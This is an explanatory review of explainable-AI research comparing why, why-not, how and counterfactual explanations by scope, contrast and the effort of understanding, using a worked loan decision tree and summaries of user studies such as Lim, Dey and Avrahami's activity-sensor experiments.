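# Why, why-not and how explanations of AI systems: scope, contrast and the effort of understanding

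## The questions people ask about a model's output

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make AI systems' outputs understandable to people. Most of its work concerns machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from patterns in training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A bank can run such a model on thousands of loan applications without anyone there being able to say why it rejected a particular one. Explanations of these models are commonly sorted by the question they answer: why the model gave a particular output, why it did not give another, or how it works in general. Some researchers expect answers to the first two questions to be easy to follow and answers to the third to take more effort. Testing this requires names for the kinds of explanation and ways to measure both effort and understanding.

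### One loan application, six questions

Suppose the bank's model is a decision tree. A decision tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no tests until the case arrives at an end point, or leaf, which holds the output. This one uses three features of an applicant: yearly income, existing debt, and whether the applicant missed a payment in the past two years. It has five leaves:

- missed payment, income of €60,000 or more: approve
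- missed payment, income below €60,000: reject
- no missed payment, debt of €20,000 or less: approve
- no missed payment, debt above €20,000, income of €50,000 or more: approve
- no missed payment, debt above €20,000, income below €50,000: reject

Ana earns €40,000, owes €25,000 and has never missed a payment. The model's output for her is "reject". She or a bank clerk could ask six questions about this output.

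| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the tree reject Ana? | She owes more than €20,000 and earns less than €50,000. |
| Why-not | Why did it not approve her? | With no missed payment, approval takes either a debt of €20,000 or less or an income of €50,000 or more, and she has neither. |
| How | How does the tree decide in general? | The five lines above. |
| How-to | What would have to change for approval? | Her income would have to rise to €50,000, or her debt fall to €20,000. |
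| What-if | What if she had missed a payment? | The output would still be "reject". |
| What-else | Which similar applicants got the same output? | Ben, who earns €42,000, owes €27,000 and has missed no payment. |

How-to and how questions are easy to confuse because of their names, but they have little in common, since a how-to answer concerns one applicant and one desired output. A how-to question is most like a what-if question in reverse. The person proposes an output and learns what change would produce it, instead of proposing a change and learning the output.

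The why-answer is shorter than Ana's route through the tree. Her route includes the test for a missed payment, but that test does not affect her result because €40,000 is too little on either branch. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a why-explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. Minimal means that removing any value would lose the guarantee. Ana has only one such set, her income and debt together. A why-not explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output. Ana has two, income alone and debt alone.

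Ignatiev and colleagues proved that each kind of explanation determines the other. Every why-explanation shares at least one feature with every why-not explanation of the same case, and no feature can be removed from it without losing that overlap. The same holds with the two kinds swapped. Ana's income-and-debt set shares a feature with each of her one-feature sets, and removing either feature would leave one of those sets unmatched. The two questions therefore draw on the same facts about the model, even if they feel different to the person asking. For decision trees, according to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), listing every why-not explanation of a case is computationally tractable, while listing every why-explanation is usually infeasible. This result doesn't establish which answer a reader finds easier.

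### Scope and style

The six answers differ in scope, since five concern Ana and one concerns the whole tree. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) defines a global explanation as one that describes how the overall model works, and a local explanation as one that accounts for a particular input and its output.

An explanation's style is separate from its scope. It may or may not be contrastive, meaning that it explains a difference between two things, and it may or may not be mechanistic, meaning that it describes the system's internal parts and how they work together. The loan tree shows that local explanations need not be contrastive and global explanations need not be mechanistic, although why-not explanations are both local and contrastive, and how explanations are both global and mechanistic.

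Ana has no missed payment, so the tree checks her debt next. Her debt is above €20,000, so it then checks her income, which is below €50,000, and the result is "reject". This explanation is mechanistic because it follows the tree's own parts in order. It is also local because it applies only to Ana and applicants like her and leaves out the other branches. The why-answer in the table is local but not mechanistic, since someone could find it by trying out inputs without seeing inside the tree.

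Suppose the bank raises the tree's €50,000 income bar to €55,000, and someone asks how the old and new trees differ. They disagree only about applicants with no missed payment, a debt above €20,000 and an income from €50,000 up to €55,000. This answer is global because it contrasts two whole models. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, produce such answers by training another model to predict where two models disagree and expressing the result as rules. Their method needs no access to the inside of either model. *VERBA* (2025) uses a language model to describe the differences in ordinary prose.

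A global contrast can be mechanistic too. "Model diffing" compares the internal representations of two models. The idea comes from version control in software, where a programmer reviews what changed instead of rereading all the code. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the technique to language models with different architectures, to isolate internal features that only one of them has.

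Some cases fall in between. *ReasonX* (2026) compares how two decision trees treat the same case and finds the changes to the input that would flip the output in both. For Ana, a raise to €52,000 would have been enough under the old tree but not under the new one, while a raise to €56,000 is enough under both.

Comparing the two loan trees took one sentence, though each tree takes five lines to write down. If short answers are easier to understand, some of the ease that people attribute to the local scope of an explanation may come from its contrast instead. An experiment that compares a local contrastive answer with a global non-contrastive one cannot separate the effect of scope from the effect of contrast.

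### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation explains why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil). For Ana, the fact is rejection and the foil is approval. A counterfactual explanation, such as the how-to answer, describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that people often conflate the two. Tim Miller's review of the social science, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), distinguishes them by whether one imagines a different outcome, as in a contrast, or a different cause, as in a counterfactual.

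The distinction is hard to see in the loan tree because the tree has only two outputs, so any change that ends the rejection brings approval. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in formal logic in *Why this and not that?*. When the foil is the negation of the fact, one of their kinds of contrastive explanation identifies the smallest set of features whose change flips the output, which is what a counterfactual explanation is supposed to do.

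Suppose the bank adds a third output, "refer to a loan officer", which replaces "approve" on the two leaves where a high income makes up for debt or for a missed payment. Ana can now ask two why-not questions with different answers. The model rejects her rather than approving her because of her debt, and rejects her rather than referring her because of her income. A counterfactual explanation that looks for any output other than "reject" might give an income of €50,000 as the change she needs, which would get her a referral but not the loan.

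Even when the foil is fixed, the smallest change and the shortest reasons can involve different features. Geibinger and colleagues illustrate this with seabirds. One classifier labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. Another labels it a seagull if it has no pouch, is under a metre in size, and has either a white body with webbed feet or a grey wing. The bird in question has a pouch, is large, and has a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and shrink the bird to under a metre. The shortest pair of reasons is that it is a pelican because it has a pouch, and would be a seagull if it had no pouch, were under a metre and had a grey wing. The second reason uses the grey wing because that is one condition, while a white body with webbed feet, which the bird already has, is two.

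The foil can also be a real case. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "Why P but Q?", where Q happened on another occasion. "Why did the tree reject Ana but approve Carla?" is a question of the second kind. If Carla earns the same as Ana and has also missed no payments, but owes only €15,000, the answer is the difference in their debts.

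### Where the list of questions comes from

The list goes back to work on context-aware applications, which are programs that act on what sensors register about a user's situation. In 2009 Brian Lim and Anind Dey showed people scenarios involving four real-world applications and collected their questions. The scenarios ranged from ordinary recommendations to critical events and unexpected behaviour. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, summarise the types of question Lim and Dey identified. Some are about the program's inputs and outputs, its certainty and how to control it, and five are about its workings: why, why not, how, what if and what else. Mohseni and colleagues report that people wanted more information when the situation was critical, and were more satisfied after getting it. Lim and Dey also ran an experiment with Daniel Avrahami that compared answers to several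 of these questions.

Liao and colleagues applied the how, why, why not and what if questions to machine learning and matched them to existing explanation methods. In doing so they found two more questions, "how to be that", which is the how-to question, and "how to still be this", which is about the changes that would leave the output the same. For Ana, that is any change that keeps her debt above €20,000 and her income below €50,000. They added questions about inputs, outputs and performance to make nine categories, which they used in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), a checklist for describing explanation systems, still includes what-if and both of the "how to" questions.

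Their matching also shows that methods and questions do not match one to one. A decision tree that approximates a more complex model mainly answers how questions, but it can also answer why, why-not and what-if questions about many single cases, much as the five lines of the loan tree contain the answers to everything Ana might ask. She would have to work out those answers herself, though, and an approximate tree may be wrong about her case.

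The six types in the table above come from Mohseni and colleagues, whose survey drew on 226 papers. They defined local and global scope separately and did not sort the six types by it. Herm's *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (2023) sorts five of the types by scope, leaving out what-if. It labels why, why-not and how-to as local, and how and what-else as global. The global label is doubtful for what-else, which Mohseni and colleagues define as a selection of training examples that resemble the input in question. Ben, for example, appears in Ana's explanation only because he resembles her. When a study averages over its "global" explanations, the average may therefore include similar cases, which is worth checking.

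### Measuring effort and understanding

The simplest way to measure effort is to ask people about it. Herm had participants rate their mental effort after each task on a seven-point scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a longer questionnaire that covers six aspects of a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, one's own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often combine the six ratings into one score from 0 to 100, which can hide changes in individual ratings. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next when each trial takes a lot of time or money. The explanations did not significantly raise the overall load, but they significantly lowered the ratings for mental demand and effort.

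Time on task is easier to record but harder to interpret. As Herm notes, participants may take a long time because they are committed to working through the explanation, or a short time because they rely on the system without much thought. Some researchers count the attributes in the explanation instead of measuring readers, which *Incremental XAI* (2024) describes as common practice. This count is at best a guess at how much effort a reader will need.

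Understanding needs other tests, which usually target the person's mental model, their own picture of how the system works. One test is to have people predict outputs for new cases. Suppose Dev earns €55,000, owes €25,000 and has missed a payment. The tree will reject him because the minimum income after a missed payment is €60,000. A reader who has seen only Ana's why-explanation, and took €50,000 to be the minimum for everyone, will wrongly predict approval. Another test is to have people state the rules in their own words and compare these with the tree. Asking people whether they feel they understand is a weaker test. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's overconfidence about how well they understand complex systems, and warns that more explanation may make it worse. The paper also rightly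 lists performance on a joint task as a separate measure, since anyone who copies the output of an accurate system will perform well without knowing how it works.

Low effort is therefore a good sign only if understanding does not suffer, since an explanation that nobody reads takes no effort at all. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues compared inductive explanations, which give examples, with deductive ones, which give a general rule. When participants had to study the explanations to predict the AI's output, they felt that the deductive ones took significantly more thinking, and they preferred and trusted the inductive ones more. But people making a real decision do not have to study an explanation. The researchers suspect that some participants found the deductive explanations too demanding and followed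 the AI's recommendation to avoid the work, which is over-reliance whenever the recommendation is wrong. A prediction test can miss this because it makes people read explanations they might otherwise skip.

Whether local or global explanations look better can also depend on the measure. Mueller and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Lamia Alam in which local justifications improved people's immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global explanations affected their final judgments of how well they understood the system. If Alam had collected only the early ratings, the global explanations would have seemed to do very little.

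## The argument that local and contrastive answers take less effort

The expectation that why and why-not answers are easier to take in than how answers rests on four claims:

1. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else.
2. An answer to that can leave out every cause that the fact and the foil share, which makes it short.
3. Short answers take less effort than long ones.
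4. An answer about one case is shorter than an answer about the whole system.

Claims 1 and 2 are about contrast and claim 4 is about scope, so a reader can accept half of the argument. For example, Herm's hypothesis that local explanations take less mental effort than global ones depends only on claims 3 and 4.

### The implied "rather than"

During a famine in India, a local farmer might give the drought as the reason, while an official of the World Health Organization might give the government's failure to store enough food. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton uses this example to argue that the two are answering different questions about the same event. The farmer is explaining why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is explaining why there is one in India rather than in other countries.

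On Lipton's account, a good answer names a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains the difference only if Jones never had syphilis, although it caused Smith's paresis either way.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser condition, that the answer should name a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil. Lipton objects with Lewis's own example, his decision to go to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash helped cause him to go there and would not have caused him to go to Oxford. Under Lewis's condition, the invitation would explain his choice even if Oxford had also invited him, which is clearly wrong.

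Lipton's condition fits the loan tree well when the foil is a real applicant, such as Carla. Ana's low income helped cause her rejection, but Carla's income is just as low, so the answer includes only the debt.

Hypothetical foils are harder, as Lipton admits, because it is often unclear what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. Ideally, we would compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, but nobody can observe that world. With an AI model, a developer can run Ana's application again with one number changed. The developer still has to choose which number to change, and in Ana's case changing either income or debt would change the outcome.

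Psychologists have made a similar claim about ordinary conversation. In *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (1991), Hilton argues that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than", and that people answer by comparing the event with a case in which it did not happen. Miller's review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Hilton and Ben Slugoski used this idea to account for which causes people mention. Faulty seals explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, because oxygen is present at every launch.

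Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and concluded that people request only contrastive explanations. But Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whom he cites, hold that some why-questions have no foil. People ask these out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and they need an unbroken causal chain as an answer. They typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports another doubt, from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can deal with contrasts without special treatment. Van Bouwel and Weber's objection matters more for AI systems, because a student who wants to know how credit scoring works may have no foil in mind, whereas a rejected applicant who expected a loan has an obvious one.

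Even people who have a foil in mind often leave it unsaid. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people work out the intended foil, using 15 short scenes with 200 participants. In one scene, Frank wants cooler air. Turning on the air conditioning would help more than opening a window, but Sally opens the window, and someone asks why.

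One group of participants chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. Other groups read the same scenes and chose what could happen next, what was closest to what had happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead best matched the foils the first group chose, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. Learning the outcome seems to change which alternatives people consider. Before they know that Sally acted, they might expect Frank to do something, but afterwards the most likely foil is Sally turning on the air conditioning.

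Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Llama 3.1 70B matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two smaller models in 6 and 5. The models' own answers about what could have happened instead did not reliably predict which foils they chose. The researchers suggest that people who ask a chatbot why-questions may need to state the foil. Otherwise they may get a short answer to the wrong question and have to ask again, which cancels some of the effort the contrast was meant to save.

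The experiment shows which foil people infer when they assume a why-question has one. It doesn't test whether every why-question has a foil, since all its options were contrastive.

### What a contrast leaves out

The argument for leaving causes out is easiest to see with a complete explanation. Miller describes Hilton's diagram of the causes in a short story about a fatal car accident. The story is a few paragraphs long, but the diagram has over 20 events and 30 causes. All of them are relevant, but nobody explaining the accident would list them all.

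A contrastive question narrows down which features an answer needs to mention. Miller imagines a program that classifies arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. If someone asks why it labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, "it has six legs" is enough. If they ask why it didn't choose a fly, which also has six legs, the answer is that the animal has two eyes instead of five. A full explanation of the label "beetle" would need all four features.

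The shorter answer can also be more useful. Lipton gives the example of a car belching black smoke. A complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine would include many causes of the car's normal operation, and removing one of those might just stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally leads to the fault. Lipton calls this advantage "sufficiency on the cheap", meaning that the answer is enough to account for the difference if everything else stays fixed.

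The reader therefore has to know, or take for granted, what stays fixed. Geibinger and colleagues' logical framework splits a contrastive answer into the two differing reasons and a shared context. One of their examples amounts to asking why three switches count as "exactly two on" when the first two are on, but as "exactly one on" when only the first is. The difference is the second switch. The shared context is that the first switch is on and the third is off, and without it the state of the second switch wouldn't establish either count. A reader needs only one fact if they already know the context, but otherwise needs three for each case.

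The same example shows how much an explanation's length depends on the language it is written in. Geibinger and colleagues also compare the two categories over all possible settings of the switches. The shortest answer mentions switches 18 times in the form of logic they use, but in English it is "two are on instead of one".

Contrast shortens an answer less when the foil is simply that the fact did not happen. Miller notes Lipton's view that answering "Why P rather than not P?" requires giving all the causes of P. The loan tree is such a case because it has only two outputs. Ana's why-answer and her why-not answer both name her debt and her income, so the contrast makes the answer no shorter. A more specific foil, such as Carla's approval, does shorten it. Winikoff has measured how much shorter contrastive answers are in practice.

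Another gap in the argument is that some of its supporters discuss the effort of producing an explanation, not of reading one. *Explaining Explanations in AI* recommends contrastive explanations partly because they address a particular case and are therefore simpler to generate than global ones. They may not be simpler to generate if a computer has to find the shortest possible answer. Geibinger and colleagues proved that finding the shortest contrast between two given cases belongs to the same class of hard problems as finding the shortest contrast between two categories in general. Miller does discuss readers, saying that complete explanations are too great a cognitive burden and that people seem "cognitively wired" for contrastive ones. If they are, a contrastive answer could be easier to understand than a non-contrastive answer of the same length.

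### Length and effort

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length of an explanation while keeping its type the same. Their explanations were decision sets, lists of rules like the five lines of the loan tree. The researchers made the rules about aliens so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Three of the six experiments were about which foods an alien would like in which circumstances, and the other three were about which medicines would suit its symptoms. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether a change in the circumstances would alter it. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who had passed the practice questions and met the other criteria.

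| What the researchers added | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in the output of each rule | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not significant |

The ranges cover the food and medicine versions. After correction for the number of tests, the effects of lines and terms were statistically significant in only one of the two versions, while the effect of new concepts was significant in both. Participants also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the explanation defined its concepts on separate lines than when the rules spelled them out. Separate definitions made the rules shorter and simpler but added lines to look through.

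Length therefore matters, but counting lines or words is a poor way to judge how much. Participants took roughly 8 to 9 seconds longer with ten lines than with two, about the same increase as from one or two new concepts. One likely reason is that readers of a rule list can skip to the line that applies. None of the changes to the explanations significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so any difficulty slowed them down instead. Participants also rated longer explanations as harder to use, though this may partly be because online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner.

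Charts show a similar pattern, with a complication. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) explains a model that predicts house prices. A detailed chart has a separate line graph for each feature, such as the number of rooms, and the reader adds up the features' effects. A simple chart replaces each graph with a single bar, which assumes that the feature's effect is a straight line. The COGAM method mixes the two, keeping curves only where they matter most.

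To find out how long each element takes to read, the researchers showed each of 305 people one of 27 charts with 4, 8 or 12 features. They warned participants that the chart would disappear before the questions and timed how long each person studied it. They divided each curve into "visual chunks", the stretches between the points where it turns up or down. Reading time went up by about 4% for each chunk, 7% for each straight-line graph and 5% for each bar, assuming the study used natural logarithms. A typical curve had between three and four chunks, so it added about 14%. The statistical model explained only about a third of the variation in reading time, even with participants' age and recall included.

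Abdul and colleagues then compared the simple chart, the detailed chart and the mixture with 398 new participants. People read the simple chart and the mixture more quickly than the detailed chart, and redrew them more accurately from memory. Yet the three groups reported the same mental effort, averaging 5.77 on a seven-point scale. The researchers think all the ratings may have been high because the task was demanding. Participants also answered questions, with the charts back on the screen, about how much the price would change if one feature changed. People with the detailed chart did best and people with the simple chart did worst, even though the simple chart was quicker to read. Some participants complained that they had to do the arithmetic from the bars themselves.

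Both experiments used only global explanations. Because scope didn't vary, the experiments are good evidence about length, but they don't show whether a local explanation is easier to understand than a global one of equal length.

### One path against the whole tree

The claim that local answers are shorter has a simple mathematical basis in decision trees. Take a balanced tree, in which every case passes through the same number of yes-or-no tests, and call that number the depth, *d*. A why-answer that follows one case from top to bottom contains *d* conditions. The whole tree has one test at the top, two at the next level, four at the level below, and so on:

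1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*d* − 1) = 2^*d* − 1

With *d* = 3, a why-answer has 3 conditions and the tree has 7 tests. With *d* = 10, a why-answer has 10 conditions and the tree has 1,023 tests. Each additional level adds one condition to the why-answer but roughly doubles the size of the tree, so the gap grows quickly with depth. The why-answer may have fewer than *d* conditions, since it can leave out tests that make no difference, as Ana's left out the missed payment.

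This compares what the two explanations contain, but a person does not always read all of it. Someone who wants to understand one rejection can follow the ten tests on its path through the depth-10 tree and ignore the other 1,013. The full difference in effort appears only when they try to learn the whole tree.

The size gap also depends on the kind of explanation. *Incremental XAI* explains predicted house prices with a short list of weights, for example that each bathroom adds $17,000. Its global and local explanations each have four weights and a constant, but the global explanation applies to every house, while a local one applies only to houses similar to the one in question. The global explanation was less accurate, with estimates that differed from the AI's prices by $68,400 on average, compared with $32,400 for the local explanations.

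### When a why-not answer is the longer one

A why-not question can also need a longer answer than a why-question. If half of the 1,024 leaves in the depth-10 tree are labelled "approve", there are 512 routes to approval, and a complete answer has to show that all of them are closed to the applicant. The ten conditions on her own route, which already make up the why-answer, are enough to show this. Her result on the first test, for example, closes every route on the other side of the tree. But the ten conditions don't show how close she came to approval by any other route, or what would have opened one, and listing that could take up to 512 entries. A why-not answer that describes only the nearest route is shorter because it leaves out the rest.

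The small loan tree has the same problem. It has three routes to approval, but Ana's why-not answer omits the one for people who have missed a payment and earn at least €60,000, because it treats her clean payment record as fixed. Omitting that route is reasonable, since it requires more of her than the others do, but someone had to make that choice for her.

Why-not answers may also be harder to think about. The psychologist Ruth Byrne has argued that people understand a counterfactual by keeping two possibilities in mind, what happened and what would have happened instead. A plain why-answer needs only one of them. If she is right, a contrastive answer could take more effort than a why-answer of the same length.

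Lage and colleagues' results give this some indirect support. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer, depending on the experiment, to judge whether a change in the input would make a difference than to make a plain prediction, and they generally made more mistakes. The explanations were equally complex for both kinds of question. But participants had to work out the second possibility themselves, while a finished why-not answer gives it to the reader. The result is therefore better evidence about the effort of finding a contrast than about the effort of reading one.

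### Paying once or paying every time

A person learns a how-explanation once and can then use it for every case, whereas a why-answer covers one case and those like it. Which takes less effort therefore depends on how many cases the person will see. To illustrate how the effort adds up with invented times, suppose it takes 20 seconds to learn one test well enough to remember it, 6 seconds to read one condition in a why-answer, and 2 seconds to apply one condition from memory.

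| | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the whole tree, once | 140 seconds | 20,460 seconds (5 hours 41 minutes) |
| Reading a why-answer, per case | 18 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Working out the answer from memory, per case | 6 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Number of cases at which learning the tree pays off | 12 | 512 |

With the small tree, each case worked out from memory saves 12 seconds, so by the twelfth case the time saved exceeds the 140 seconds spent learning the tree. A bank clerk might reach twelve cases in a morning, but Ana, who has one application, never will. With the large tree, the calculation mostly shows that nobody should try to memorise it, since few people could remember 1,023 tests.

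The calculation assumes that people remember a global explanation once they have learned it. *Incremental XAI* tested this with 160 people, each of whom saw one kind of explanation for 30 house prices. For each house, participants estimated the AI's price without an explanation, estimated it again with the explanation in view, and then saw the actual price. Each person in the global group saw the same five numbers every time, while each person in the local group could see up to 150 different numbers over the 30 houses. Two other groups had explanations in between, one with separate lists of weights for ordinary and large houses, and the other, the "incremental" group, with a list for ordinary houses and adjustments for large ones.

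The researchers expected people to remember the global weights best and the local ones worst. But when participants were asked to reproduce the numbers at the end, their recall of most weights did not differ significantly between groups. Recall of the constant did differ, and the incremental group came closest, with an average error $456,000 smaller than that of the global and local groups. Seeing the same five numbers 30 times apparently made them no easier to recall than a general impression of 30 different lists.

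The global explanation made people faster. Without an explanation in view, the global and incremental groups took 47 seconds per estimate, compared with 56 seconds for the other two. But the global group was the least accurate, with an average error of $270,000 on houses that cost about $590,000, compared with $173,000 for the other groups together. With the explanations in view, the average error was $145,000 for the global group and $66,000 for the others. The groups did not differ in how helpful they found the explanations or how easy they found the task.

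Some of the global group's errors probably occurred because its explanation matched the AI less closely than the others did. A global explanation that reproduces the model exactly, like the five lines of the loan tree, might have led to fewer errors. For large houses, where a single list of weights fits badly, the two in-between explanations led to better unaided estimates than the global or local explanations.

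## A simulated activity sensor: why, why-not, how-to and what-if compared

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) reported the first controlled comparison of these kinds of explanation in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*. They showed participants a simulated sensor that used a decision tree to detect whether its wearer was exercising. Participants studied 24 examples, each with the sensor's readings and the resulting output. Some saw only the examples, while others also received why, why-not, how-to or what-if explanations.

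The researchers then took the explanations away and tested what people had learned. People couldn't look up the answers in the explanations, so the results are fairly good evidence about the mental models they had formed.

### Four answers from one tree

A small tree with invented numbers shows how a program can produce all four answers. It uses the wearer's body temperature, pace and heart rate, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and has four leaves:

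- temperature 5 or below, pace 7 or below: not exercising
- temperature 5 or below, pace above 7: exercising
- temperature above 5, heart rate 3 or below: not exercising
- temperature above 5, heart rate above 3: exercising

Suppose Elif has a temperature of 4, a pace of 5 and a heart rate of 2. The output is "not exercising". To answer a why-question, the program follows her readings down the tree and lists the conditions they meet, a temperature of 5 or below and a pace of 7 or below. To answer a what-if question, it sends different readings down the tree and reports the output. With a pace of 8, the output would be "exercising". To answer a how-to question, it works backwards from a leaf with the desired output and finds that Elif needs a pace above 7 if her temperature stays the same.

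The why-not question takes more work because, as with the loan tree, a complete answer has to rule out every path to the other output. Elif misses the first path to "exercising" because of her pace, and the second because of both her temperature and her heart rate.

Lim and colleagues predicted for this reason that why-not answers would take more effort to understand than why-answers. To avoid the problem, they showed participants only the nearest path to the other output. In Elif's case that is the first path, because only one reading rules it out. This was a sensible shortcut, but it meant that the experiment didn't test the prediction in its original form. No participant had to work through several failed paths, so any disadvantage of the why-not answers must have some other cause.

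Lim and Dey, two of the researchers, met the same problem again when they built a working application. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* describes Laksa, a 2011 prototype that tells friends and colleagues whether someone is available. It uses rules about six factors, including the person's location, their calendar and who is asking. When someone is unavailable, answering "why?" takes one list of conditions, but answering "why not available?" takes several, one for each set of conditions that would have made them available.

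Other parts of Laksa didn't have this problem. To explain why it places a user in the office, the program draws a map on which a circle around the user's estimated position overlaps a circle around the office. To explain why it doesn't place the user there, it draws the same map with the circles apart. For sounds, it uses one bar chart of the evidence for and against "talking" for both explanations. Whether a why-not explanation is longer than a why explanation therefore depends on the type of model and on how the designer presents the explanation. The several-paths problem is worst with rules and trees, which the 2009 experiments used.

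### What people learned

Lim and colleagues ran two experiments, the first with 53 people and the second with 158. Why-answers led to the best results:

| Explanation while learning | Correct test answers | Time per test question |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 80.0% | 26.3 seconds |
| Why-not | 74.2% | 22.0 seconds |
| None | 61.7% | 17.0 seconds |

People who studied only the examples got more than three in five questions right, so they learned something from the examples. Why-answers raised that score by 18.3 percentage points, and why-not answers raised it by 12.5, about two thirds as much.

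The difference was larger when people were asked to state the tree's rules. After 24 explained examples, those who had learned from why-answers gave only 1.19 correct rules on average, compared with 0.79 for those who had learned from why-not answers.

How-to and what-if answers did worse than why-not answers. What-if answers may have done worse because each one is only another example, a set of readings with an output, and the learner still has to find the condition that connects them. How-to answers do contain conditions, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

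Later papers don't always report these results correctly. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) is right that why-answers gave the best understanding. But *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports that why-not answers did no better than the other types, although they did better than how-to and what-if answers. The error matters because the paper uses the experiment as early evidence on whether counterfactual explanations work.

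More recent evidence on counterfactual explanations, which are close to how-to answers, is mixed. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested them with an AI system that predicts the course of business processes. They significantly improved people's performance, particularly among participants who had been told that the system's accuracy was low. All participants used the same system, and the paper suggests that those who doubted it read the explanations more critically.

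*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two forms of counterfactual explanation with feature importance scores and with no explanation, using house prices. One form gave a single point at which the prediction would change, and the other gave an interval. Earlier work had found that the single-point form helped, but this experiment did not confirm those benefits for understanding or trust.

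### The same facts, learned differently

It is odd that why-answers did better than why-not answers, because the two were logically equivalent in these experiments. In Elif's case, for example, the why-answer is that her temperature is 5 or below and her pace is 7 or below. A why-not answer based on the nearest path, in the style Lim and colleagues used, is that her temperature is 5 or below and her pace is not above 7. These conditions are the same, so anyone who fully understands one answer knows everything in the other.

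Lim and colleagues offered two explanations for the gap. One is that the why-not answers used negative wording, which is harder to understand. The other is that people failed to combine two rules that only work together. Someone might remember that a pace of 7 or below means "not exercising" and forget that this holds only at a low temperature.

The second explanation would account for why the gap was wider for rules than for test answers. Suppose a participant learns only the half-rule about pace and applies it to everyone. In the invented tree, the half-rule is always right when the temperature is 5 or below. When the temperature is higher, the output depends on heart rate, and the half-rule is right only by luck. If every reading from 1 to 10 is equally likely, that happens 42% of the time:

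(0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42

The first product is the chance of a heart rate above 3 together with a pace above 7, where the half-rule correctly gives "exercising". The second is the chance that both readings are low and it correctly gives "not exercising". Half of all cases have a low temperature, so the half-rule is right in 71% of cases overall:

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.42) = 0.71

A person who knows half of one rule can therefore score much higher than the 50% expected from guessing. Asking them to state the rules would reveal the mistake much sooner. The numbers are invented, and the real participants may have gone wrong in other ways, but the example shows that people can understand the rules poorly and lose only a little accuracy.

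A later study gives some support to the first explanation, negative wording. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in automated rooms, such as a speaker playing for no apparent reason. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. At the end, they rated the language and content of both types of explanation. The causal explanations scored much higher for language (4.24 against 2.94), but the two types were about equal for content (3.53 against 3.65).

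Some of the counterfactual sentences were awkward in the way Lim and colleagues had in mind. For example, participants read that the blinds would be all the way down "if the plant lights were not off". A better template could have avoided the double negative, so part of the low score may be due to the template rather than to counterfactual explanations in general. The study was also small, its participants were recruited through personal contacts, and it measured what they liked, not what they understood.

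These experiments did not directly test either explanation, because the why-not answers differed from the why answers in both the question and the wording. A researcher could separate the two by giving one group negatively worded why answers ("because her pace is not above 7") and another positively worded why-not answers ("because her pace is only 5"). If the group with the negatively worded answers did worse, the gap would be due to the wording rather than the contrast.

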